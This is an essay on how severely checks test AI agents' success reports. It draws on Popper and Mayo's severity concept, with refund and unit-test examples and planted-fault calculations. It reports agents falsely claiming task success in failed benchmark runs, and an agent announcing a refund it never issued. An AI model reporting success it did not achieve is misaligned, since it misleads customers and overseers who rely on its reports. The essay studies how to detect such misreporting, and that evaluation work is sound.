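# Judging whether an AI agent's success report passed a severe test

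## Success reports, checks and the idea of a severe test

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customers, book travel and update records. When an agent stops, it usually states that the task is complete, and it often points to a check that the work passed. Such a statement is a success report, whether it comes from the agent or from a benchmark, which is a shared set of tasks for comparing AI systems. A self-report is an agent's success report on its own work.

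A severe test is one that a claim would probably have failed if the claim were false. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, and Deborah Mayo built a general account of evidence around it in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). Both wrote mainly about scientific hypotheses, but the same standard can apply to checks on an AI agent's work. A passing check is strong evidence that the agent did its task only if the check would probably have failed had the agent not done it. Neither philosopher proposed this use, and the standard needs some adapting to fit it.

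### A refund and four ways to check it

Suppose a customer of an online shop wants a refund for a $40 kettle, order 5117. The shop's agent can read the order database and call the payment system. After a minute it writes, "I have issued your refund of $40."

The kettle example is invented, but Monojit Banerjee describes a similar scenario in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, written for the software company Salesforce. An agent announces a refund and the customer leaves satisfied, but someone later checks the billing system and finds the invoice unpaid because the agent never called the refund tool. Banerjee explains that the model's output during each run determines whether a tool is called, so two runs with identical code and prompts can end with the same sentence but leave the billing system in different states.

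Before anyone can check the work, someone has to state exactly what a pass is supposed to support. This statement is the task claim. For the kettle, it might be "the shop sent $40 back to the card that paid for order 5117". The claim could be false because the agent never called the payment system, refunded the neighbouring order, or sent $4 instead of $40, or because the card company declined the transfer an hour later. Each particular way for the task claim to be false is a failure mode, and the quality of a check depends largely on which failure modes it can expose.

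What the check examines also matters. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, distinguishes the transcript (the record of everything an agent did and wrote during a run) from the outcome (the state of the agent's environment when the run ends). If a flight-booking agent finishes by saying that the flight is booked, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

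A check is any procedure that returns pass or fail on an agent's work. The most familiar checks in software are unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Anthropic gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives agents real problem reports from popular Python projects. An agent's fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before. In the kettle example, unit tests could show that the shop's refund function works, but not whether the agent ever ran it on order 5117.

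Comparing database states comes closer to a severe test. After the agent stops, a script compares the database with what a finished task should have left there. In Anthropic's worked example of a refund task, the script looks for a ticket with the status "resolved" and a refund with the status "processed". A second check requires that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less. This would expose an agent that wrote a friendly sentence without issuing the refund, but it could still pass a refund that the card company later declined. A narrow comparison would also miss a case Banerjee describes, in which the agent refunds the right invoice but alters another customer's record.

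Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody wrote a script to check for. Anthropic lists human grading as the gold standard for quality, though it is slow and expensive. But a reviewer who reads only the conversation has the same evidence the customer had, so the review adds nothing on this point unless the reviewer also opens the payment records.

The fourth kind of check is an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's work, usually against written criteria. AI judges cost less than people and can grade free text, but they have biases. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, agreement with human graders fell toward 70% when the competing models were close in quality, and judges could favour longer answers or whichever answer came first. Those findings concern comparisons between answers, so the 70% figure does not apply to checking refunds,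 but similar biases may still lead a judge to pass a transcript because it is fluent and sounds complete.

### False passes and false fails

A check can pass work that does not meet the task claim (a false pass) or fail work that does (a false fail).

| | The check passes | The check fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The shop sent the $40** | Correct pass | False fail. Example: the script expects "40.00", finds "40" and returns a fail. |
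| **The shop did not send the $40** | False pass. Example: the database row reads "processed", but the card company declined the transfer. | Correct fail |

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) uses the term "outcome validity" for the property a check has when a positive result is equivalent to task success. Such a check must pass every successful attempt and reject every failed one. A check can do one of these well and the other badly.

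False fails are easy to underrate because they make the agent look incompetent. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. A researcher at the company then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed and less restrictive software connected the model to its tools. False fails account for some of the increase but not all of it, since the software changed too.

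Sometimes the disagreement is about the task claim itself, which has to be exact before anyone can fill in the table. On a flight-booking problem, the same model found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for, but the check failed it. That was a false fail if the task claim was "the customer got the best available result", but probably not if it was "the agent kept to the policy as its designers meant it".

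Someone who already has a pass has a narrower worry, that the pass might be false. Philosophers of science faced another form of this problem long before AI agents existed, when they asked under what conditions an observation that fits a theory supports it.

### Popper's risky predictions

In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalls Vienna in 1919, where students were arguing about Einstein, Marx, Freud and Alfred Adler, a psychologist who explained behaviour through feelings of inferiority. Popper worked with Adler for a while and once described to him a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory. Adler explained the case easily, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience, and Popper replied that with this new case it was presumably thousand-and-one-fold.

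Popper was bothered that Adler's and Freud's theories could explain any behavior. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. In Adler's terms, the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue. Freud's theory explains the first man by repression and the second by sublimation. Admirers saw these constant confirmations as the great strength of the two theories, but Popper came to see them as a weakness, because a theory that fits every possible case gains no support from fitting another one.

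Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight, so that stars close to the sun should appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could look for the shift by photographing the stars during an eclipse and again at night. If the photographs had shown no shift, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that confirmations are easy to find for almost any theory and should count only when they result from a risky prediction, one that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail. He called evidence corroborating when it came from a serious but unsuccessful attempt to refute a theory.

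This idea applies to the kettle refund. An agent can write "I have issued your refund" whether or not any money moved, much as Adler could explain either man. Checking the customer's card statement for the $40 is a riskier test, because the entry would be missing if there were no refund.

But Popper's idea does not fit perfectly, because he wanted to separate scientific theories from unscientific ones, and nobody doubts that "the shop sent $40" is refutable. Mayo suggests a helpful change, which is to look for risk in the inquiry instead of the theory by asking whether this particular test could have come out badly for the claim. A refutable claim can still pass a test that had no chance of refuting it, and this is the usual problem with agents' success reports.

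### Mayo's weak and strong principles

Mayo states the severity requirement in a weak and a strong form. The weak form only covers when data fail to support a claim. Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was practically certain to produce that agreement and could hardly have exposed a flaw. Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test". The word "practically" means that a slim chance of a bad result is not enough to make the method an adequate test.

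Her favourite example is a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, paints bull's-eyes where the holes cluster, and shows the barn to visitors as evidence that he can shoot. The data agree with that claim. One could even calculate how unlikely a poor shot would be to hit so many bull's-eyes if they had been painted first. But the calculation is irrelevant, because a poor shot who painted the targets afterwards would end up with the same barn. Agreement between data and claim is therefore not enough. A visitor also needs to know what the procedure would have produced if the claim were false, which can't be learned from looking at the barn.

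The strong principle adds that there is evidence for a claim just to the extent that it has survived a test that was highly capable of finding it wrong. Mayo (2024), in *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics*, treats severity as the probability that the test would have found the claim flawed if it is flawed. More precisely, it is the probability that the test would have given a result that agreed less well with the claim if the claim were false. The weak principle is easier to defend, and Mayo is content for readers to accept only that one. An evaluator who did so could dismiss bad checks but would have no basis for relying on good ones.

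Mayo's example of weighing herself shows how a test justifies that kind of reliance. Before a trip to Britain, she steps on three scales, two at home and one at the doctor's office. They nearly agree, and all three register the extra three pounds when she holds three copies of her one-pound book. After the trip, every scale shows that she has gained four or five pounds, but still weighs the books correctly. One scale might be wrong, but it would be a preposterous coincidence if all three were right about the known weights and wrong together only about hers, so she accepts that she has gained about four pounds.

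The argument depends on the books because Mayo already knows their weight and can use them to test the scales. An evaluator can extend her example to checks on agents by giving a check a deliberately wrong solution and seeing whether the check rejects it. If a script that checks refunds passes an order that was never refunded, its other passes are much weaker evidence.

### What error statistics adds to Popper

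Popper demanded severe tests but never adequately explained when a test is severe. Mayo blames his rejection of induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Calling a test severe means that it would probably have exposed the claim if the claim were false, which amounts to calling the test reliable. Popper held that nobody can justify such a statement. For him, high corroboration therefore recorded only past successes and gave little ground for expecting more. Mayo dismissed his tests as "white-glove affairs of logical analysis" in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), a passage of which is reprinted in her 2018 book. Popper once wrote to her that he regretted not studying statistics.

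In statistics, an error probability is the probability that a method will lead to a mistaken interpretation of data. Mayo calls the methods that rely on these probabilities error statistics. An error probability describes the method, not a degree of belief in the claim, and many Bayesian statisticians reject this use of probability.

A tea-tasting test from the 1920s shows the calculation. Muriel Bristol-Roach turned down a cup of tea from the statistician Ronald Fisher because he had put the milk in first. Fisher doubted that anyone could taste the difference, so he tested her with cups in random order, and she got every cup right. Mayo supposes instead that she had 16 cups and got 9 right. Someone who only guesses has a 0.5 chance on each cup and will get 9 or more right about 40% of the time. A guesser would therefore do worse only about 60% of the time, so 9 out of 16 is weak evidence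 that she could taste the difference. Getting all 16 right would be much stronger evidence, because a guesser would do that with probability 0.5 to the power of 16, or about once in 65,000 attempts.

These figures hold only if the experiment ran as described. If Fisher had secretly dropped every cup she got wrong, the published figure would still have been one in 65,000, but a guesser would have been nearly certain to get a perfect record, as in the painted barn example.

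Mayo argues that error probabilities bear on a single case as well as the long run, and she supports this with the example of the scales. If a weighing procedure rarely errs over many weighings, no one would say that it shows nothing about her weight today. But a good long-run record is not sufficient, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* sums up her position as treating it as a necessary condition only. A refund script might be right about 99% of a shop's orders, simply because 99% of refunds go through, and still be unable to detect the fault in order 5117.

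*Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity*, a critical commentary on the 1996 book, objects that the book gives no early hint of how to calculate severity. The standard significance level is a probability calculated on the assumption that the hypothesis under test is true, whereas severity depends on what would happen if the claim were false. The tea-tasting experiment avoids this difficulty because "she can taste the difference" is false only if she is guessing, and the probability of guessing correctly is known. "The shop sent $40" can be false in many ways, and nobody knows in advance how often each occurs. Calculating the severity of a refund check therefore requires a list of failure modes and some knowledge of how the check behaves on each.

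A failed test shows that there is an error somewhere but not where it is, a problem Mayo takes from the physicist Pierre Duhem. A prediction depends on assumptions about instruments and conditions as well as on the hypothesis, and any of these may be wrong. When a refund check returns a fail, for example, the fault may lie with the agent or with the script. Mayo's remedy is to test the pieces of the problem separately, which is more or less what the researcher at Anthropic did by going through the CORE-Bench grading.

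### The nearest precedent in AI

Mayo's *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025) argues that severity should apply to claims about how well an algorithm performs, because the idea applies wherever people learn from data and can err. The closest worked example is instead about whether AI models see as people do.

Deep neural networks, a class of AI model with millions of adjustable parameters, recognise objects in images about as well as people. Many researchers inferred that the networks do it in a similar way. Bowers, Malhotra, Adolfi and colleagues (2023), in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, replied that the evidence fails even the weak principle. A model with so many parameters can solve a task in many ways, and most studies had done nothing that would have revealed any difference from human vision. In their view,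 predicting the data better than another model is not enough.

Mayo's blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition* (January 2026) describes one experiment that did look for a difference between people and networks. Both learn to sort objects from labelled examples, without being told that the category depends on how an object's parts are arranged, such as which part is above which. On new objects that keep the arrangement, the networks appear to do just as well as people. The experimenters then keep the parts but change the relation, so that what was above is now below. People no longer put the object in its old category, but the networks still do, apparently because they learned to go by the parts, which were enough to predict the right label during training.

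Before the swap, the hypothesis that the network uses relations and the hypothesis that it uses parts predicted the same answers, so a thousand more correct answers would not have favored either one. Testing either hypothesis required an object for which the two predicted different answers.

Other vision researchers have run into the same limit. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* explains that it was reasonable to treat the most accurate model as the most human-like while models were much worse than people. Now that accuracy is level, researchers have to compare individual mistakes, and earlier such studies found striking mismatches between the errors of people and those of networks. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, go much further, writing that current deep networks account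 for almost no findings reported in psychology. The conclusion from the experiment with the swapped parts does not depend on that sweeping claim.

Bowers and colleagues partly blame peer review for the rarity of such experiments. They report that reviewers and editors tend to regard results that refute a claimed similarity to people as merely "negative" and ask for "solutions", meaning models that do resemble people. Mayo proposes calling the refutations "falsifying results", because they undermine the claim rather than just failing to find an effect. She also doubts that adjusting a network until its answers match the human ones would restore the claim, since matching answers were never good evidence of a shared mechanism.

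She wondered in her post whether the field was changing. Bowers replied in the comments that he saw some progress, but not much. As a sign of progress, he mentioned a recent competition, run by the Brain-Score project, that asked researchers to build tests that models fail. But a toolkit for running controlled vision experiments on networks had been rejected twice by the machine learning conference NeurIPS and once by another, ICLR. One reviewer said it was unclear how to improve the models after testing them.

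Bowers's most striking example is Centaur, a model of human behaviour that appeared in *Nature* and predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. All 160 comparisons used held-out data, and none changed an experiment to test a hypothesis about how Centaur works. When Bowers and colleagues changed the materials, Centaur could often recall 256 digits in a memory task on which people manage about seven, and it could respond accurately in one millisecond in a reaction-time task. *Nature* declined to publish the critique. Its editor wrote that Centaur's creators had acknowledged it was not a theory, and that nobody should expect it to reproduce human behaviour in extreme situations.

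Bowers does not accept that a limited memory is an extreme expectation for a model of human memory, and he seems right about that. The editor is still partly right. If the claim is only that Centaur predicts held-back data from familiar kinds of experiment, then 159 successes out of 160 amount to passing a demanding test. If the claim is that Centaur works as a human mind does, the 159 successes barely test it and the 256 digits are strong evidence against it. Claims about an agent's task are more modest, since they concern what happened rather than how a mind works, but the severity of a test still depends on the claim. A database row that reads "processed" may be a severe test of "the agent called the refund tool" and a poor one of "the customer has the money".

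## How severely one passing check tests the claim that a task is done

In their handbook chapter *Error Statistics*, Mayo and Spanos (2011) set two conditions for a severe test. The data must fit the claim, and if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that fit the claim less well.

Both conditions are easy to translate to checks on agents, because a check has only two results. A pass is the result that accords with the task claim, and the only result that accords less well is a fail. The second condition then asks how probable a fail would have been if the work were wrong. Since work can be wrong in many ways, it makes sense to ask this separately for each failure mode:

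> severity of a pass against a failure mode = probability that the check fails, if the work is wrong in that way

This formula applies Mayo and Spanos's definition to a new case; they do not give it. If a script would catch 9 in 10 refunds that went to the wrong order, its pass has a severity of 0.9 against that failure mode, and the script's false-pass rate for it is 0.1.

The 0.9 probability of a fail describes a range of refunds that are all wrong in the same way. For one particular faulty refund, the probability is either 0 or 1, because a script normally returns the same answer each time it runs on the same database. The wrong order might belong to the same customer or to a stranger, for example, and the script might catch the error only when the order is a stranger's. AI judges add some randomness because they can grade the same transcript differently on different occasions.

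### One pass, four claims

Mayo and Spanos treat severity as a function of the test, the result and the claim, so nobody can call a check severe without saying which claim it tests.

Suppose the shop's refund function ignores discount coupons, so customers who use them get back more than they paid. A coding agent edits the function, and all 200 of the shop's unit tests pass. One new test simulates buying a $50 lamp with a 10% coupon and returning it, then checks that the refund is $45. The shop's developers could draw at least four conclusions from this one pass.

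| Task claim | A way it could be false | Would the tests then fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | One of the 200 tests fails | Yes, by definition |
| The stated bug is gone | The fix works for 10% coupons but not for 25% ones | Only if a test uses another discount |
| Nothing else broke | Gift-card refunds now go to the wrong account | Only if a test covers gift cards |
| A maintainer would accept the work | The fix duplicates 300 lines of existing code | No |

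The first claim passes with the highest possible severity, but it contains very little information about refunds. Mayo and Spanos acknowledge that trivially true claims do best on severity alone, and say severity has to be balanced with informativeness. An agent that reports "all tests pass" has made a modest claim and tested it well. Problems arise when a reader mistakes it for one of the other three claims.

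The new test somewhat supports the second claim, since it failed before the edit and passed afterwards. But this mostly rules out one rival, that the agent left the bug as it was. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, warns against accepting a claim because it beats a single rival when there are others. In her example, one white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis as strongly as possible. It hardly tests the 90% figure, though, because 30% or 60% would also fit. Similarly, the lamp test refutes "the bug is untouched" but does little to rule out "the agent fixed it only for 10% coupons".

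The claim that nothing else broke covers everything that depends on the refund function, but the 199 older tests support it only for the features they exercise. The last claim, that a maintainer would be happy with the code, is even further from what the tests measure. Maintainers care whether code is readable and in the right place, and unit tests don't check for such things. Mayo agrees with the statistician Philip Stark that the most serious problem in statistical practice is testing hypotheses unconnected to the scientific ones. Using unit tests to show that a maintainer would be happy is a milder case of this problem.

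Mayo (2013), in *Severity as a 'Metastatistical' Assessment*, shows why adding to a claim can greatly lower its severity. Suppose a measurement of starlight has severely tested general relativity, and someone adds that kuru, a brain disease, spreads through funerary cannibalism. The combined claim has very low severity, because the starlight would look the same if the part about kuru were false. The two parts of "the bug is gone and a maintainer would accept the code" are more closely related, but unit tests support the whole claim no better than they support the part about the maintainer.

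### Writing the claim as a postcondition

Programmers already have a way to make such combinations explicit. A postcondition is a list of facts that must hold after an operation. For the kettle refund, the list could be:

- The shop made a refund payment for order 5117.
- The amount was exactly $40.
- The money went to the card that paid for the order.
- There was only one such payment.
- The card company had not returned the money three days later.
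- No other customer's record changed.

Each item is the opposite of a failure mode, so the list makes it easy to see which failures a check could catch. A script that reads only the refund's status gives evidence about the first item and perhaps none of the others.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use postconditions for tools that can partly succeed. A request may time out after the server has carried it out, or an operation with several parts may report success after completing only some of them. They define success as all the expected effects being fully and correctly present. For an invoice, their postcondition requires a row with the right invoice number and the right amount. A script that checked only for the row would pass the job even if the number or amount was missing or wrong.

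The verifier can also return "unknown", because some databases take a while to show a change. A script that treats "unknown" as a pass is a less severe test for any failure that shows up late, such as a declined transfer.

A postcondition can still leave out an important requirement of the task. In another task from Mansoor and colleagues, the agent must create a customer record, set its status to active and send exactly one welcome message. They say the task mainly tests for duplicate messages, but their written postcondition covers only the status and the activation time. A check based on that postcondition alone would pass an agent that sent five welcome messages. Their experiment counts duplicates separately, so the omission may not affect their results.

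Someone then has to match each item on the list to evidence. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a proposal for organising agent evaluations, requires every claim to name the condition that passed or failed and to cite the evidence for it. It also distinguishes evidence from proof, because genuine evidence may not establish the claim. For instance, a tool's result proves the effect of a call only if the record also cites the call. In the kettle example, the message "refund successful" would not be enough without the request showing the order and amount.

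### A check that rejects at random

The formula for severity has a gap, because it can give a high score to a check that doesn't depend on the work. For example, a check might ignore the agent's work and fail 95% of everything at random. If the work is wrong, the probability of a fail is 0.95, so the formula gives a pass a severity of 0.95 against every failure mode. But correct work passes just as rarely, so a pass provides no evidence about whether the work is correct.

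The statistician Joseph Kadane raised this problem as a serious criticism of significance tests. If you flip a coin that lands tails 5% of the time, and reject any hypothesis when it lands tails, you will reject a true hypothesis only 5% of the time. That meets the usual standard, even though you never look at any data. Kadane called this nonsense, but said the rules of significance testing allow it.

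Mayo (2012), in *Return to the comedy hour on significance tests*, replies that the rules do not allow Kadane's procedure. A result counts against a hypothesis only if it conflicts with what we would expect if the hypothesis were true, and a hypothesis about diabetes implies nothing about coin tosses. In her view, the procedure isn't really a test because it lacks an adequate measure of fit.

The first of the two conditions keeps the random check from counting as a severe test of an agent's work. In a footnote to her 2025 article, Mayo explains that she and Spanos count a result as according with a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The random check passes correct and wrong work with the same probability, 0.05, so a pass does not accord with the claim, and the high figure for the second condition is irrelevant.

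Taken literally, though, this is a very weak requirement. A check that fails 95% of wrong work and 94% of correct work would meet it, because correct work would pass with probability 0.06 and wrong work with probability 0.05. The check would also still have a severity of 0.95. But out of 100 correct refunds and 100 wrong ones, about six correct and five wrong ones would pass, so the check would be almost as useless as the coin.

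Mayo's informal version of the rule is stricter and works better here. Mayo says there is evidence that an error is absent to the extent that it goes undetected by a procedure highly capable of signalling it "if and only if it is present". The nearly random check fails the "only if" part because it rejects most correct work. An evaluator who reports a check's severity should therefore also report how often the check passes correct work. Otherwise a script that rejects "40" because it expects "40.00" could seem rigorous just because it rejects a lot.

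### Blind spots and averages

Sensible checks can also behave like Kadane's coin, but only for some failure modes. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) explains why mathematically. A grader's verdict can depend only on the information it receives, so if two cases look identical to the grader but deserve different verdicts, it must get at least one wrong.

A script might check a refund by reading its status, order number and amount from a database. The row is the same whether the customer kept the money or the card company sent it back an hour later, so the script is equally likely to pass in both cases. A pass is therefore no evidence that the card company accepted the transfer. Running the script again or making it stricter will not help unless it gets a new source of information.

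A single average can hide this. The figures below are made up, but they show how it happens.

| Failure mode | Severity of a pass | Share of the old agent's failures | Share of the new agent's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never issued the refund | 0.99 | 80% | 10% |
| It refunded the wrong order | 0.99 | 10% | 10% |
| It refunded the wrong amount | 0.95 | 5% | 10% |
| The card company declined the transfer | 0 | 5% | 70% |

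With the old agent, the average severity, weighted by how common each failure is, is 0.94. The shop then switches to a new agent that almost never forgets to issue a refund. Most of the remaining failures are declined transfers, so the average falls to 0.29, even though the script hasn't changed. The new agent may well fail less often overall, so a refund that passes may be more likely to have succeeded than before. But a pass now does much less to rule out the failures that still happen.

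Mayo discusses a joke about a similar average. A woman tosses a coin to choose between a scale that is always right and one that is right half the time. She gets the bad scale, knows it, and still says that her method is right 75% of the time. Mayo agrees with the statistician David Cox that she should report the precision of the scale she used. Unlike the woman, the shop doesn't know which failure, if any, has happened to order 5117. But it may know something relevant, such as that the customer's card has expired. In that case, the 0 in the bottom row is a better guide to this refund than either average.

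Another option is to report the worst case. Mayo and Spanos do this in a worked example with 100 measurements whose mean is 0.4 and whose standard deviation is 2. They ask how severely these data test the claim that the true mean is greater than 0.2. The claim is false if the true mean is 0.2 or lower. They calculate the severity at 0.2, where the error is hardest to detect, and get 0.841. Lower values give higher severities, so the severity is at least 0.841 for every true mean that would make the claim false.

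The worst case is less informative for agents because it is almost always zero. Someone can nearly always think of a failure that a given check would miss, so every check looks equally bad. A better response is to narrow the claim. As Mayo and Spanos put it, a pass rules out errors that would very probably have led to a worse result. The script in the table has a worst-case severity of 0.95 for the claim "the agent issued a refund of the right amount for the right order", at least over the failure modes listed. It has a severity of 0 for "the customer kept the money". Reporting both figures is more useful than reporting the average of 0.94, although the average is still a reasonable guide for a shop that only wants to estimate how many bad refunds the check will miss in a month.

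### Who decides which failures are likely

Averages need weights, and even a table without weights needs a list of failure modes. Statisticians have raised a version of this problem against severity itself. *Error and Inference* (2011), a critical review of a book by Mayo and Spanos, objects that severity's second condition depends on how one models the case where the claim is false. It adds that a claim and its denial can be so close that a high probability of detection is unrealistic. For instance, if the shop refunds $39.99, "the shop sent $40" is false, but a script that rounds to the nearest dollar would miss the error.

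Mayo and Spanos have a good answer to the part about closeness. In their version of the scales example, a man's weight readings show no change after a trip to Paris, and Mayo and Spanos conclude only that he gained no more than an amount the scales would easily detect. An evaluator can likewise claim only that the refund was right to within a dollar.

The other part of the objection is harder to answer, because someone still has to choose the list. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, acknowledges this. It asks experts to judge whether the criteria capture the right things for the problem and whether there is enough evidence to decide, and says that neither judgement is a quantifiable metric. In its example, a chatbot must not give advice that would increase the risk of spreading measles. An epidemiologist fails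 one of its replies for ignoring the patient's vaccination status, and regards that single reply as sufficient evidence of failure. One good reply would not have been sufficient evidence that the chatbot avoids such advice.

The people who handle the shop's payments are probably the best judges of a refund, because they know how often card companies decline transfers. Mansoor and colleagues make a similar point about postconditions, which a system cannot work out from a tool call alone because they depend on domain knowledge. The company that sells the agent is a worse choice because it benefits from a list of easy failures. Past complaints can help set the weights, but they include only the failures that somebody noticed, so a failure mode that no check has caught will look rare even if it is common.

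It is also unclear how to treat failures that nobody listed. Mayo faces the same question when the severity of a statistical test can't be calculated. She calls it low, because the person claiming evidence has to show that there is some, but she presents this as a convention and allows others to call the severity undefined. The choice makes little difference to a shop deciding whether to trust a pass, because either way the shop has no reason to think it has ruled out a failure mode missing from the list.

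### Planted wrong solutions

The severity figures so far have been invented. An evaluator can estimate real ones by running the check on many solutions known to be wrong and counting how many it rejects. These solutions serve the same purpose as the books on Mayo's scales.

Suppose the evaluator creates 60 faulty refunds and the script rejects all of them. It would be a mistake to conclude that the false-pass rate is zero. A script that let through one fault in 50 would still reject all 60 about 30% of the time. The usual approach is to find the false-pass rate *p* at which 60 rejections in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

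> (1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Rejecting all 60 faults puts a 95% upper bound of about 4.9% on the check's false-pass rate. If the true rate were that high or higher, the check would have passed at least one of the faults with a probability of 95% or more. The claim "the false-pass rate is below 4.9%" has therefore passed a test with a severity of 0.95. The same experiment tests the claim "below 2%" with a severity of only about 0.70. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 rejections in a row, and a single false pass among the 60 would raise it to about 7.7%.

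The calculation treats the planted faults as independent random draws from a larger population of faults, and the bound holds only for that population. If all 60 are refunds that the agent never issued, the bound doesn't apply to declined transfers. Planting 15 faults from each of four failure modes tests more kinds of failure but raises the bound for each mode to about 18%. The evaluator has to accept a looser bound for each mode, test fewer modes, or plant more faults.

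If the same person writes the script and plants the faults, they will plant faults they have thought of, which their script is likely to catch. Sixty rejections were then nearly guaranteed, even if the script would miss other faults. It is better to have someone else plant the faults, or to use mistakes that agents have really made. Even so, the false-pass rate may be higher on a real agent's work than on planted faults.

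The evaluator should also plant some correct solutions. A broken script that rejects everything would catch all 60 faults, and the check that rejects 95% of work at random would catch them all about 5% of the time. Either would almost certainly reject most or all of 60 correct refunds, which would reveal the problem.

### Combining two checks

If one check misses too many wrong refunds, the shop can require two checks to pass. Suppose each misses 20% of wrong refunds. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of wrong refunds. If they miss the same refunds, the second check adds nothing. Two scripts that read the same database row may well miss the same refunds, but a script and a look at the customer's card statement probably won't.

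Two checks can also miss the same faults without having identical blind spots, because some faults are hard for any check to catch. Suppose half of the wrong refunds are easy to catch and neither check misses them, but each check misses 40% of the hard half. Each check then misses 20% of all wrong refunds. Even if their misses are independent among the hard refunds, both miss the same 16% of those. That is 8% of all wrong refunds, twice the 4% found by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

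Mayo calls it "lift-off" when a conclusion is more reliable than any of its premises, as when three different scales all show the same weight gain. She contrasts this with arguments built like a tower, which collapse if one stone fails. Checks on an agent can combine in either way. A script and a card statement can give lift-off if both are evidence of whether the money arrived. But if one check covers the amount and another covers the recipient, the claim that the right person got the right amount is only as well tested as the weaker check allows.

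Requiring two passes also produces more false fails. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of good refunds, the pair will reject 5% to 10%. The shop could avoid this by accepting a refund when either check passes, but that would let through more wrong refunds. If the misses were independent, 36% would get through, up from 20% with one check. Letting an agent retry until a check passes can raise the risk of a false pass in a similar way.

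## Whether evaluators need severity or probability

Knowing how severe a check is does not tell an evaluator how probable it is that the agent did the task. Many philosophers think this probability is what people want from evidence. Most of them are Bayesians, who start with a probability that a claim is true (the prior) and use the evidence to work out a new one (the posterior). Applied to agents, their objection to severity has four steps:

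1. Someone holding a pass wants to know how probable it is that the agent did the task.
2. That probability depends partly on the base rate, meaning the share of attempts that succeed.
3. Severity is calculated without the base rate.
4. So severity does not give that person what they want.

Everyone in the debate accepts that the posterior depends on the base rate and that severity does not. They disagree about whether an evaluator should try to estimate the posterior.

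### A severe pass that is probably false

Suppose a check passes 95% of correct refunds and 5% of wrong ones, so a pass has a severity of 0.95, and suppose the agent gets only 1% of refunds right. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct and 95 of those pass. The other 9,900 are wrong, and 495 of those pass too. Only about 16% of the 590 passes are correct refunds.

Bayesians usually write this calculation with odds:

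> odds of success after a pass = odds of success before × (probability that correct work passes ÷ probability that wrong work passes)

Here the odds start at 1 to 99. The pass multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, which gives 19 to 99, again a probability of about 16%.

The philosopher Colin Howson raised this problem in 1997 with a medical test that never misses a disease but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Only one person in 1,000 has the disease, so a randomly selected person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. Howson argued that "this person is ill" has nevertheless passed a severe test by Mayo's standard. Dethier (2025) explains in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* that Howson was accusing Mayo of a well-known fallacy, confusing the probability of a result given a claim with the probability of the claim given the result.

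Peter Achinstein's version has more extreme numbers. The test catches 80% of cases and gives a false alarm for one healthy person in 50,000, but only one person in ten million has the disease. Someone who tests positive then has a 0.4% chance of being ill. Achinstein's complaint is milder than Howson's. He says that passing a severe test is not a good enough reason to believe a hypothesis, and that we want induction to give us good reasons for belief.

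### A weak report that is probably true

The same arithmetic can make weak evidence look good. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 runs by customer-service agents on the benchmark tau2-bench. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and claimed success in 616 of the runs they failed. If they also reported success in every run where they succeeded, they made 8,762 success reports, about 93% of which were true.

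But the reports are a weak test. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 753 ended with the agent admitting failure or handing over to someone else, and another 361 ended ambiguously. If the ambiguous endings don't count as success reports, a success report has a severity of about 0.64. Counting them lowers the severity to 0.44 and the share of success reports that are true from 93% to 89%.

The 93% figure also depends on other assumptions. Advani classified only the closing messages of failed runs, so nobody knows how many successful agents reported their success. If only 70% did, about 90% of the success reports would be true. The calculation also assumes that the benchmark correctly identified which runs succeeded.

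Most of the 93% comes from the base rate. Someone who read none of the reports could be 82% sure that any given run had succeeded. An agent that wrote "done" after every run would be right in 82% of these runs, but its reports would have a severity of zero.

### What Mayo and Spanos reply

Mayo writes in *Error Statistics and Learning From Error* (1997) that when a claim's truth varies from case to case and its frequency, or base rate, is known, "the error statistician can use it too". Statisticians developed significance tests for the many scientific hypotheses that have no such frequency. For example, light either bends near the sun by the predicted amount or it doesn't, and we didn't draw our sun at random from a population of suns.

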